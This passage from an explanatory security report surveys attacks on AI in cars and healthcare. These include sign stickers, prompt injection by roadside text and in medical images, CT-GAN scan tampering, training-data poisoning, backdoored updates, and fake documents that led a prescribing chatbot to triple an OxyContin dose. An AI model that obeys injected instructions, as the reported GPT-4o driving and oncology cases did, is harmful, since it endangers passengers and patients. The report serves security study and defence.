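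Eykholt and colleagues tested black and white stickers on a real stop sign against two classifiers they had built themselves. The first classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 fixed positions and in 84.8 percent of the frames sampled from smartphone video, which they filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. The second read it as a speed limit of 80 from 80 percent of the positions and in 87.5 percent of the frames. Both read the clean sign correctly in the same tests. Some margins were narrow. At five feet and an angle of 15 degrees, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 39 percent and "Stop" 30 percent.

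These were white-box attacks, and the researchers cropped each picture around the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. With rougher, partly random cropping, the stickers produced the intended wrong answer only 70 percent of the time on one classifier and 60 percent on the other. In reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the attack did not work on standard detectors, the models that find objects in a whole scene. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of RP2 had fooled a detector.

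### Two inches of tape

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool the sign reader of a commercial car in real driving conditions. The security company McAfee published the best-known test of this kind in 2020, after 18 months of work on Tesla's 2016 Model S and Model X. These cars used a camera system from Mobileye, whose cameras were then in more than 40 million vehicles.

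McAfee's researchers began with four stickers they had computed against their own classifier, which made the Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85. They then removed stickers to see when the attack would fail, but it kept working. In the end, a single piece of black tape about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough. As with the blurred logos on phishing pages, an attacker could do this without computing a gradient, although the researchers had used more elaborate methods before finding it.

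The tape could also make the car speed up if the driver double-tapped a lever to engage cruise control. The car then took its target speed from the sign and began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both models sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, its testers braked well before the car reached 85 mph. A driver who noticed the wrong number on the display could also have braked.

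McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. Neither announced plans to fix the cars already on the road, though Mobileye said its newer cameras dealt with the problem. In very limited tests, the tape did not fool a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera. Although McAfee has a commercial interest in security threats, it described the work as highly academic.

### Thirty tests on four cars

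A successful attack on one type of car doesn't show how many other types are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues therefore borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, each from a best-selling brand, and tried to hide road signs from them with stickers. They didn't know how the cars' models worked, so they designed the stickers to fool two public models and tested whether the stickers also fooled the cars. They computed them with RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE. Two of the cars could read a stop sign and three could read a 25 mph sign, including one that could read both, which made five targets. The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations of method, public model and target three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage.

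Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time, and the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for attacks on unfamiliar models in the papers that introduced the three methods. The earlier figures didn't predict which method would do best. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, but never worked, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9 percent, and accounted for one of the two successes. Poor copying is unlikely to explain the failures, because the remade stickers performed about as well as the originals, or better, against the models they were designed for.

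Wang and colleagues suspected that some cars stored a sign's location after detecting it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A sticker that hides a sign in most frames may be useless against such a car, because the car can store the sign after detecting it clearly once.

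Suppose a car passes through m stretches of road before it reaches the sign, each long enough for it to store what it sees, and an attack works in each stretch with probability x. An attack that hides a sign has to work in all of them, so it succeeds with probability xᵐ. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the first figure is about 3 percent and the second about 97 percent. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to rescore the hiding attacks under white-box conditions, at 25 to 35 mph:

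| Method | Average success per frame | Success if the car stores signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

But storage can't explain every failed attack. All six attacks on the one car that didn't store signs failed, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. Wang and colleagues call storage one potential major factor and leave other causes to future work.

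The low test speed probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. The cars detected signs from up to about 50 metres away, a distance that takes about 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If a hiding attack has a 90 percent chance of working in each second, it has a 10 percent chance of lasting 22 seconds and a 66 percent chance of lasting four. The 6.67 percent success rate is good evidence that published stickers don't work on cars in general, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the success rate on a normal road. The tests also covered only one model per brand, and carmakers may use different cameras in different models.

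### False signs and written instructions

An attacker who makes a car detect a sign that isn't there has the same advantage. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resemble a logo or street art but that a model recognises as a traffic sign. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. In tests on commercial cars from two leading brands, with two types of sign, the pictures succeeded 97 percent of the time. The average across all the researchers' physical tests was 83.3 percent.

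This is stronger evidence of a weakness in cars on sale than the sticker tests provide, though it comes from a preprint whose researchers tested their own attack on only two brands. The commercial cars displayed false signs on their dashboards but were not shown to crash. Ma and colleagues report that their pictures always caused unnecessary emergency stops, but only on a research platform. The worst outcome they describe is a car that detects a 5 km/h limit on a motorway and brakes with traffic behind it.

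Some experimental driving systems decide what the car should do using a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and replies in text. An attacker can give such a model an instruction by writing it on a roadside sign, a form of prompt injection. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *CHAI* on a driving system called DriveLM, running either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the openly available InternVL. They assumed that the attacker could query the model beforehand and knew the developer's standing instructions to it, but didn't know the model's internal design.

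In the first stage of the attack, another language model generates short commands and refines them based on which ones work. In the second, an optimiser chooses among these commands and adjusts the sign's colours, keeping whatever works across a set of images. In one picture of a pedestrian crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" had no effect until the researchers changed its colours, but overall the choice of words made more difference than the look of the sign.

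On street images not used to optimise the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's intended action 82 percent of the time with a sign and 2 percent without one. InternVL did so 51 percent of the time with a sign and 33 percent without, so much of its apparent failure rate was unrelated to the attack. The researchers then printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another one. The rate at which GPT-4o wrongly decided to proceed rose from 4 percent to 88 percent with the sign on the other vehicle, and to 92.5 percent with the sign to one side. In one case, the model's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD".

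GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and later models may be better at rejecting such instructions. But Burbano and colleagues attribute the greater success of their signs on GPT-4o to its superior text recognition, so better reading alone doesn't help. A car can't ignore all text either, because it has to obey some of it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) demonstrates both errors in edited street scenes. A model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT", and in another scene it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. Adding a check for whether a sign was relevant to the journey stopped the model from following the billboard.

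*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that requires less of the attacker, who chooses the text and where to place it without querying the target. The attack worked on several models and in several physical settings. There seems to be no published test of written signs on a language-model system driving a full-sized car on a road, so these results show how such models behave, but not how a robotaxi with other sensors and safety checks would respond.

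### People who have attacked robotaxis

The people on record as attacking robotaxis have used much simpler methods. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel began disabling Waymo and Cruise driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods, according to *Waymo self-driving taxi vandalized and set ablaze by San Francisco crowd* (Thubron, 2024). This is a borderline case of an attack on a model, because the cone changes what the sensors pick up but can take the car out of service without making the software misjudge anything. The software presumably detects an obstacle and keeps the car still, which would normally be the safe response, and there is no driver to get out and remove the cone.

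Other attackers have physically attacked the car. On 10 February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and threw lit fireworks inside, setting it on fire. Thubron found no clear motive, although residents had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles. In July 2026, police there arrested a man who had climbed onto a Waymo car and torn pieces off its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026). International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* adds that he had shouted at the sensor.

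In Denver, the police link one man to at least 30 attacks on Waymo cars since the service began there in September 2026. He stopped his own car in front of them, placed cones around some of them and threw eggs. The costs and penalties fit the earlier inequality well. Eggs are cheap, and the district attorney's office at first saw no crime because the cars were undamaged, as Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo disagreed, since it had to take each car out of service for cleaning. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* puts Waymo's total costs at about $2,000, or less than $70 per attack. Nobody has identified the man or established his motive, though his car came from a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease, which might suggest a grievance about lost work.

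A simple attack can still endanger a passenger. In May 2026 two people attacked a Waymo car in San Francisco while a man sat in the front seat. SFist's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) relays his account that for about ten minutes, while they shattered the windshield, he couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. A human driver could have tried to drive away. A robotaxi that stops whenever someone stands in front of it protects pedestrians, but it also lets an attacker hold it in place.

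The inequality may also explain why nobody seems to have used a computed sticker. Protesters want people to see their protest, and a cone on a hood is far more visible than a misread speed limit. Thieves and extortionists have no obvious way to make money from one wrong reading. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could remove the stop sign, which would endanger every driver, not only those in cars with vulnerable cameras. A sticker makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to affect certain cars without human drivers noticing, such as one trying to discredit a manufacturer.

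A successful sticker attack could look like an ordinary mistake by the car, and nobody can check unless the manufacturer has kept the camera image. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for arson.

Robotaxis can also fail when nobody attacks them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars caused gridlock because they couldn't get through intersections where the traffic signals had gone dark, according to SFist. An attacker who cut the power could presumably also block streets with robotaxis, perhaps without intending to.

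### States and suppliers

Governments worry that a state could order a supplier under its control to leave a backdoor in a car's software, or to send a harmful update to every car of one type. An attack through the organisation that builds the car would not require going near the road, and it would reach far more vehicles than a sticker. It would also take the patience and resources of attackers at the upper levels of RAND's scale.

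The US Commerce Department issued a connected-vehicle rule against this threat in January 2025. It covers passenger-vehicle technology with a sufficient link to China or Russia, specifically software for automated driving and the hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, such as cellular and Wi-Fi equipment. The rule also stops manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

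The department reasoned that both governments can compel companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate, and that a connected car collects sensitive data and accepts remote commands. It based its case on what such access would make possible. This standard of evidence differs from the one used for Denver or Los Angeles, but it is reasonable for pre-positioning, which is designed to go unseen.

The rule's software ban begins with model year 2027, so it affects cars that reached dealers in 2026. The hardware ban begins with model year 2030, partly because carmakers objected that they needed time to trace and replace parts from suppliers several steps up the supply chain. China's government called the measure protectionism in the name of security. Another objection is that a supplier's nationality is only a rough guide to risk, because a state can also break into an American or German supplier.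 The automated-driving part of the rule applies only to systems that can do all the driving, so it excludes ordinary driver assistance such as the sign readers in the sticker tests.

### Who can act against an altered sign

Outside the United States, the main law on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which applies in the EU, Japan and several other countries. It requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity from a vehicle's design to the end of its life. They must assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle, test their protections and watch for attacks after sale. A government approval authority examines the evidence and can refuse to let the vehicle onto the market. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new cars since July 2024, and the AI Act largely leaves vehicles to approval rules of this kind. US manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and the federal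 road safety agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

The regulation's list of threats deals mostly with servers, communication channels, software updates and external connections. It doesn't specifically mention stickers on road signs, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that altered signs are irrelevant after several published tests on commercially available cars.

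ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard from 2021, describes how to do this engineering work. A manufacturer judges how feasible an attack is and weighs that against the possible harm, including injury. To judge feasibility, it can rate the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment the attack requires, which resemble the knowledge, access and resources in a threat model. McAfee's tape attack took 18 months to discover, but anyone who has read about it can repeat it in a minute with no expertise, so its feasibility rating should have risen on the day it was published.

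Four bodies share the responsibility, and each can do something different about an altered sign:

| Body | Main responsibility | What it can do about an altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The security of the vehicle | Improve the model, compare signs with a map, limit how far one sign can change the speed |
| Approval authority | Checking the vehicle type before sale | Ask for evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with the risk |
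| Fleet operator | Running the cars and helping passengers | Compare readings from many cars, avoid the street, report the sign |
| Road authority | Signs and signals | Clean or replace the sign |

Only the road authority can remove the cause, but it may not know that a piece of tape is confusing cars. A robotaxi operator is better placed to notice, because dozens of its cars may pass the same corner in a day and it can compare what they detect. Privately owned cars have no such operator, so the manufacturer has to detect the problem, if the cars send back any data. Even when the manufacturer knows of a weakness, older cars may keep it for years, as Tesla's and Mobileye's replies to McAfee suggest.

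City governments often maintain the streets but do not control the robotaxis on them. After Waymo cars blocked roads in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, the mayor wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for state rules on major events and emergencies. According to SFist, he wanted Waymo to share more information about its operations with local agencies and prove that its cars could respond to breakdowns in real time. Similar information would help a city find a sign that robotaxis keep misreading.

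Ma and colleagues' pictures would get around this division of work. The attacker leaves the real signs alone, so an inspector would find nothing wrong, and a poster that looks like an advert may be legal. The road authority has nothing to repair, so the defence falls to whoever can change the car's software.

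## Medical imaging and clinical language models

In healthcare, the people with the most to gain from fooling a model often produce its input as part of their job, unlike someone who tapes over a road sign to trick a car. A dermatologist takes the photograph that a model judges, billing staff choose the codes that an insurer's software checks, and a drug company collects the scans that show whether its drug works. Any of them can alter the input without breaking into a computer system.

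Imaging models analyse scans and photographs for signs of disease. Clinical language models summarise records, draft letters to patients and answer questions about treatment. An error by either kind of model can lead to an unnecessary operation or leave a cancer untreated, and months may pass before anybody notices.

### Doctors, firms and insurers with something to gain

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) begins with how American insurers pay for care. A clinic sends the insurer codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatment, and the insurer decides whether to pay, typically using software that looks for fraud. Because insurers want to pay as little as possible, many clinics already adjust what they submit to get the highest payment. Some practise upcoding, billing for a related but more expensive service than the one they performed.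 The paper describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

Other adjustments are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to refuse that combination. It suggested billing instead for the syndrome's component conditions, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen them to influence the insurer's decision.

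Finlayson and colleagues expect these habits to carry over to models that read images. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a model rates a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might first send photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checks whose skin is in each picture, the dermatologist might add a faint pattern that makes the model detect melanoma. He might also get that result by turning the camera, which would be hard to call fraud because a dermatologist can hold a camera at any angle.

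Some people would manipulate medical models for reasons other than money. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller could word the notes so that an insurer's model doesn't refuse the prescription. In an invented example, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" changes the patient's risk score from high to low. A drug company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment so that a regulator's algorithm measures a bigger improvement. Insurers have an interest in errors that save them money. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) points out that either side could redirect billions of dollars by secretly influencing a diagnostic model that both trust.

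The 2018 paper also tested the attack on three models, which looked for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The researchers altered each image in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct diagnosis and θ stands for the model's learned values. L is a loss like J in the road-sign formula, but it is measured against the correct answer, so the attacker tries to increase it. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL, so each step moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, and Π pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from the original. One model classified a harmless mole as benign with more than 99 percent confidence, but after such an attack it classified the mole as malignant with 100 percent confidence, even though the two images looked identical to a human.

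Black-box versions of the attack also succeeded. Medical images are easier targets than road signs in one respect: clinics take them from standard positions, so the change doesn't have to work from a new angle in every frame. But the researchers built all three models themselves, following published designs, and the sticker tests on commercial cars showed how poorly attacks can transfer from public models to products.

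The 2018 paper also affects the earlier comparison of two frauds. With the invented numbers, sending another patient's scan earned the fraudster $14,500 and altering pixels earned $4,000. But eye photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Altering pixels leaves the identifying features intact, so it becomes the better option if this check cuts the success rate of a borrowed scan from 0.5 to below about 0.24. A defence against simple fraud can therefore push a fraudster towards attacking the model.

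In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in healthcare. It is hard to tell whether that has changed. A prosecutor who catches a clinic billing for diseases its patients don't have only needs to prove that the claims were false, not how they got past the insurer's software, and the insurer has little reason to publicise the weakness. Fraud against a model could therefore appear in court records as ordinary billing fraud. The argument for this attacker rests more on motive and opportunity than on recorded cases.

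As a defence, Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a hash, a short code computed from the image, at the moment of capture. Any later change to the image would produce a different hash, which would expose added noise but not a carefully chosen camera angle or a note worded for the model. They are unsure whether regulators should act early, because early rules might commit hospitals to the wrong threat model, and keeping useful models out of hospitals until they resist every attack might do more harm than good.

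### Tumours added to and removed from scans

Faint noise added to a scan may fool a model but not a radiologist. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed how to fool both using generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. As the two train against each other, the first gradually learns to make convincing fakes.

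The program cuts a small cube out of a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, at the spot the attacker wants to change. It blanks out the middle of the cube, and one of two generators fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. The first, trained on 169 real lung nodules 10 to 16 mm across and on shifted and rotated copies of them, adds a large nodule. The second, trained on tiny harmless nodules, adds healthy-looking tissue. The program then adds noise, because a smooth patch would stand out, and pastes the cube back into the scan. Each pair of networks took 26 hours to train on one graphics card, using free public scans. Once trained, the program needs no human help, so malware could run it on a hospital network with no internet connection.

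Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 analyzed the same scans. The table shows how many of the altered scans misled each radiologist and the model.

| Reader | Cancer added (30 scans) | Cancer removed (30 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years | 29 | 28 |
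| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 | 26 |
| Screening model | 30 | 26 |

On the 20 unaltered scans, the four readers made one error between them. Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the scans with added cancer and 87 percent of those with cancer removed. These percentages are rough, since there were only five scans of each kind. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes, so training might help somewhat.

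Simple tricks were enough for phishers, but when the researchers pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans without fitting them to the surrounding tissue, the radiologist who examined the scans recognised all ten as fakes.

Having a doctor check the model's answer, a common safeguard for medical AI, offers little protection against this attack because both rely on the same false scan. The attack would work equally well in a hospital with no model. CT-GAN is therefore better evidence of poor scan security than of a weakness in machine learning.

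### Thirty seconds in the scanner room

To use CT-GAN, an attacker has to reach the scan before the radiologist reads it. Mirsky and colleagues tested how hard this was in a working hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the network that stores the scans. They hid it under a floor panel. The installation took 30 seconds, and they could control the device wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

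They then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner's workstation sent the scan over the network twice, once unencrypted and once over a connection that should have been encrypted but was also readable. Within ten minutes, the device also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The company that made the storage software, which had over 2,000 installations, confirmed that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". The standard file format for scans can include a digital signature that would reveal tampering, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital's storage system use one.

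Findings from one hospital can't establish how common such weaknesses were, and the hospital may have fixed them since. The method suits an insider or a hired intruder targeting a particular patient, since somebody has to enter the building. A remote attacker had other options, because a quick search found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 scan-storage servers exposed to the internet.

### Misinformation in the training data

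An attacker can also corrupt a clinical language model long before a hospital installs it. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this with The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. They replaced 0.001 percent of the training tokens, the words and word fragments a model learns from, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors. In a test with false claims about vaccines, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, the same 0.001 percent. The 2,000 fake articles this required cost about $5 to generate, and harmful output rose by 4.8 percent.

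The increase is modest, but ordinary testing would have missed it because the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks developers commonly use for medical language models. Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's output against a structured database of medical knowledge, a method that caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content.

Even an amateur could afford to spend $5 on the text. The attacker also needs no access to a hospital, because a hospital that adapts somebody else's model inherits whatever that model learned from the web. Getting the text into the training data would be harder than in the simulation, where Alber and colleagues put it there directly. An attacker would have to publish it, wait for a developer to collect it and hope that it got through the developer's filters. The attacker also couldn't choose which hospital or patient it affected, so this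 kind of poisoning would suit someone who wants to spread a belief or promote a drug better than it would suit a fraudster or an extortionist.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

Prompt injection lets an attacker target a single patient. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT and ultrasound scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. They asked vision-language models to describe each image and hid an instruction in the request, in the image itself or in the image before it. One instruction was to name the organ but state that it looked healthy. They ran 594 attacks on four models.

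| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate is roughly the difference between the first two figures, so it excludes cancers the model would have missed anyway. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, tiny or low-contrast text that a doctor could easily overlook worked about as well as large, clear text. Low contrast made the attack much less effective on the two Claude models.

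Clusmann and colleagues also tried two defences. A second copy of the model, instructed to look for malicious content and correct the first, did not stop the attacks. Telling the model to behave ethically cut the injection success rate on Claude-3.5 from 64.8 to 27.8 percent, but it did not protect the other three models.

Even without an attack, the models missed 17 to 41 percent of the cancers, so a hospital could hardly have relied on them for diagnosis. The study also tested only instructions to hide disease. An attacker who can alter scans inside a hospital might do better with CT-GAN, which fools doctors as well as models. Prompt injection is more useful to someone who controls only one file, such as an outside clinic that sends a patient's scans to the hospital on a disc.

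Instructions can also create false findings. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 surgical video clips, with tasks that included detecting bleeding and finding a sponge or needle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80 percent of the time without an attack, 45 percent with a misleading text prompt, and 50 percent with false text shown throughout the video. The other three models' accuracy fell from 65–74 percent to 16–26 percent. In clips without bleeding, text that falsely reported bleeding lowered the accuracy of the openly available Qwen 2.5-VL from 70 to 3 percent.

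Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and occasionally flagged an inconsistent watermark. Making the models reason step by step on the bleeding clips helped Qwen resist the false text but made OpenAI's o4-mini do worse. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### Chatbots that advise and prescribe

Attackers can manipulate a chatbot's medical advice without altering a scan. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models. Their prompt injections succeeded in 94.4 percent of all trials and in 91.7 percent of those with the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide during pregnancy.

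A successful injection isn't always dangerous, however. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark covering 13 models, separately measures how often an attack changes the answer and how often the answer could cause serious clinical harm, and the two rates can differ considerably. More of the failures were moderately severe when the injected instruction came from a document the model had looked up than when it came directly from the user. A success rate like the one Lee and colleagues report therefore needs a measure of harm beside it, which their result for the most dangerous scenarios partly provides.

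Researchers have also attacked a product in public use. In December 2025, Utah's Department of Commerce launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. The department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these renewals as routine and based on guidelines. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), this was the first time US law had allowed an AI system to take part in such renewals.

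In January 2026, the security company Mindgard gave a Doctronic chatbot fake regulatory updates. The chatbot then accepted that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended and changed the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin to 30 mg every 12 hours, triple the usual level for most adults. Doctronic and the state of Utah replied that Mindgard had tested the company's public chatbot, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). The test shows that false documents could mislead a chatbot on the market, but not that anyone could have obtained drugs this way.

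A system that issues prescriptions would attract people who want drugs for themselves or to resell. Like a fraudulent clinic, they could gain something of value by giving the system false information. But a patient usually has to give a real name to collect a prescription, which makes them easier to catch than a spammer.

### Extortion groups

Extortion groups are the attackers hospitals face most often, and they have done far more recorded harm than anyone who has attacked a medical model. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth, processes payments and insurance claims for much of the US health system. In February 2024, the group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the portal had not required a second proof of identity. Nine days later, the group encrypted Change Healthcare's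 systems.

UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the attack had affected the data of about 190 million people. Pharmacies had trouble processing prescriptions, and clinics went unpaid. When the American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals that March, 94 percent reported financial damage and 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care.

Synnovis runs laboratory tests for several London hospitals. In June 2024 the group Qilin encrypted Synnovis's systems, and hospitals could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual. NHS England counted 10,152 postponed outpatient appointments and 1,710 postponed procedures at the two worst-affected hospital trusts. In 2025 one of those trusts, King's College Hospital, said that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

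Both attacks targeted organisations, and neither depended on a weakness in a model. But the access these groups had would also be useful for attacking a model. An intruder with nine days inside a hospital's network might be able to alter scans before a model processes them, relabel archived images that a developer will use to train the next version, or copy the model. If the hospital runs a language model, the intruder could rewrite its standing instructions.

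Mirsky and colleagues describe how attackers with such access could extort a hospital by altering a few scans and demanding payment to reveal which ones. If the hospital makes 200 CT scans a day, it would have 1,800 suspect scans after nine days. The radiologists in the CT-GAN trials spent about ten minutes on each scan, so rereading them all would take 300 hours. Rereading would also not reliably identify the altered scans, because even radiologists who knew about the attack misdiagnosed most of them. The hospital would need untouched copies from the scanners or have to scan the patients again.

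An extortion group has little reason to switch from encrypting a hospital's data to altering its scans. Encryption stops work immediately and shows the victim that the attack is real, whereas a hospital might dismiss a threat about altered scans as a bluff. Secret changes are more useful to someone who wants to harm a particular patient, or to a state that wants to discredit a hospital system in a crisis.

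### Duties of the device maker and the hospital

US rules cover ordinary intrusions more fully than attacks on models. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, enacted in December 2022, sets the main duties for makers of "cyber devices". The American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) summarises these as products whose hardware or software can go online and could be open to attack. Many imaging models sold as medical devices would fit this description.

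The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it will find and fix vulnerabilities after the device is sold. It must also supply a list of the device's software components, which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes as a way to trace where each part came from. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance* explains that a maker can fix a less serious flaw in a regular update but has to fix one that could cause uncontrolled risk as soon as possible.

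FDA (2026) is the current guidance on these duties and replaced a version from June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as a minor revision meant to match the agency's new rules on quality management. A January 2025 draft FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices deals more directly with models and lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft as threats to consider. Both documents recommend ways to satisfy the law but do not bind the maker.

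The Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. This duty covers scans altered in storage and leaks through language models. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* (2026) describes one such leak, in which an injected instruction makes a poorly secured model list every patient with HIV. The rule fits less well when a model misreads a genuine record, because the record itself remains intact and private.

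HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* proposed a stricter rule in December 2024. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027*, it would require a second proof of identity, which was missing at Change Healthcare, and expand the encryption requirements, which would address the kind of weakness that Mirsky and colleagues found. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the new date is only a projection. The existing rule stays in force until final action.

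Which regulator is responsible also depends on the product. The FDA reviews medical devices, and the health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA, but a state office approved the Doctronic pilot. The Next Web argues that the FDA should set the rules for these systems, because a state programme can't be trusted to catch the risks.

### Who checks an updated model

A maker may want to retrain a model after hospitals have started using it. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new FDA review. The same 2022 legislation that added section 524B also lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The maker can then check and release those updates itself, without a new FDA review of each one.

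This arrangement catches accidental loss of accuracy better than it catches sabotage. A poisoned update could pass the maker's tests, as the corrupted models in Alber and colleagues' study passed the usual benchmarks. A backdoored model would behave normally until an input contained its trigger. An attacker who got into the maker's network could reach every hospital that installed the update, much as a compromised supplier could reach every car of one type.

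Before switching to a new version of an imaging model, a hospital can test it on old scans with known diagnoses. This would show whether the new version works worse on the hospital's patients or scanners, but it would probably miss a backdoor. Looking for a backdoor requires examining where the training data came from and who could change it, and usually only the model's maker has those records.

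Language models that don't count as medical devices may get no FDA review. If a hospital sends its notes to a model on another company's servers, that company can replace the model at any time unless the contract restricts this. The hospital can't test the new model until it finds out about the change.

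## Power and water control systems

A false reading in a utility's control room can affect everyone supplied by the same power lines or water pipes, whereas an altered medical scan endangers one patient. Hospitals mostly face criminals who want money, but the best-known attacks on power and water systems came from states, their sympathisers and, in one case, a former employee.

### What models do in a utility

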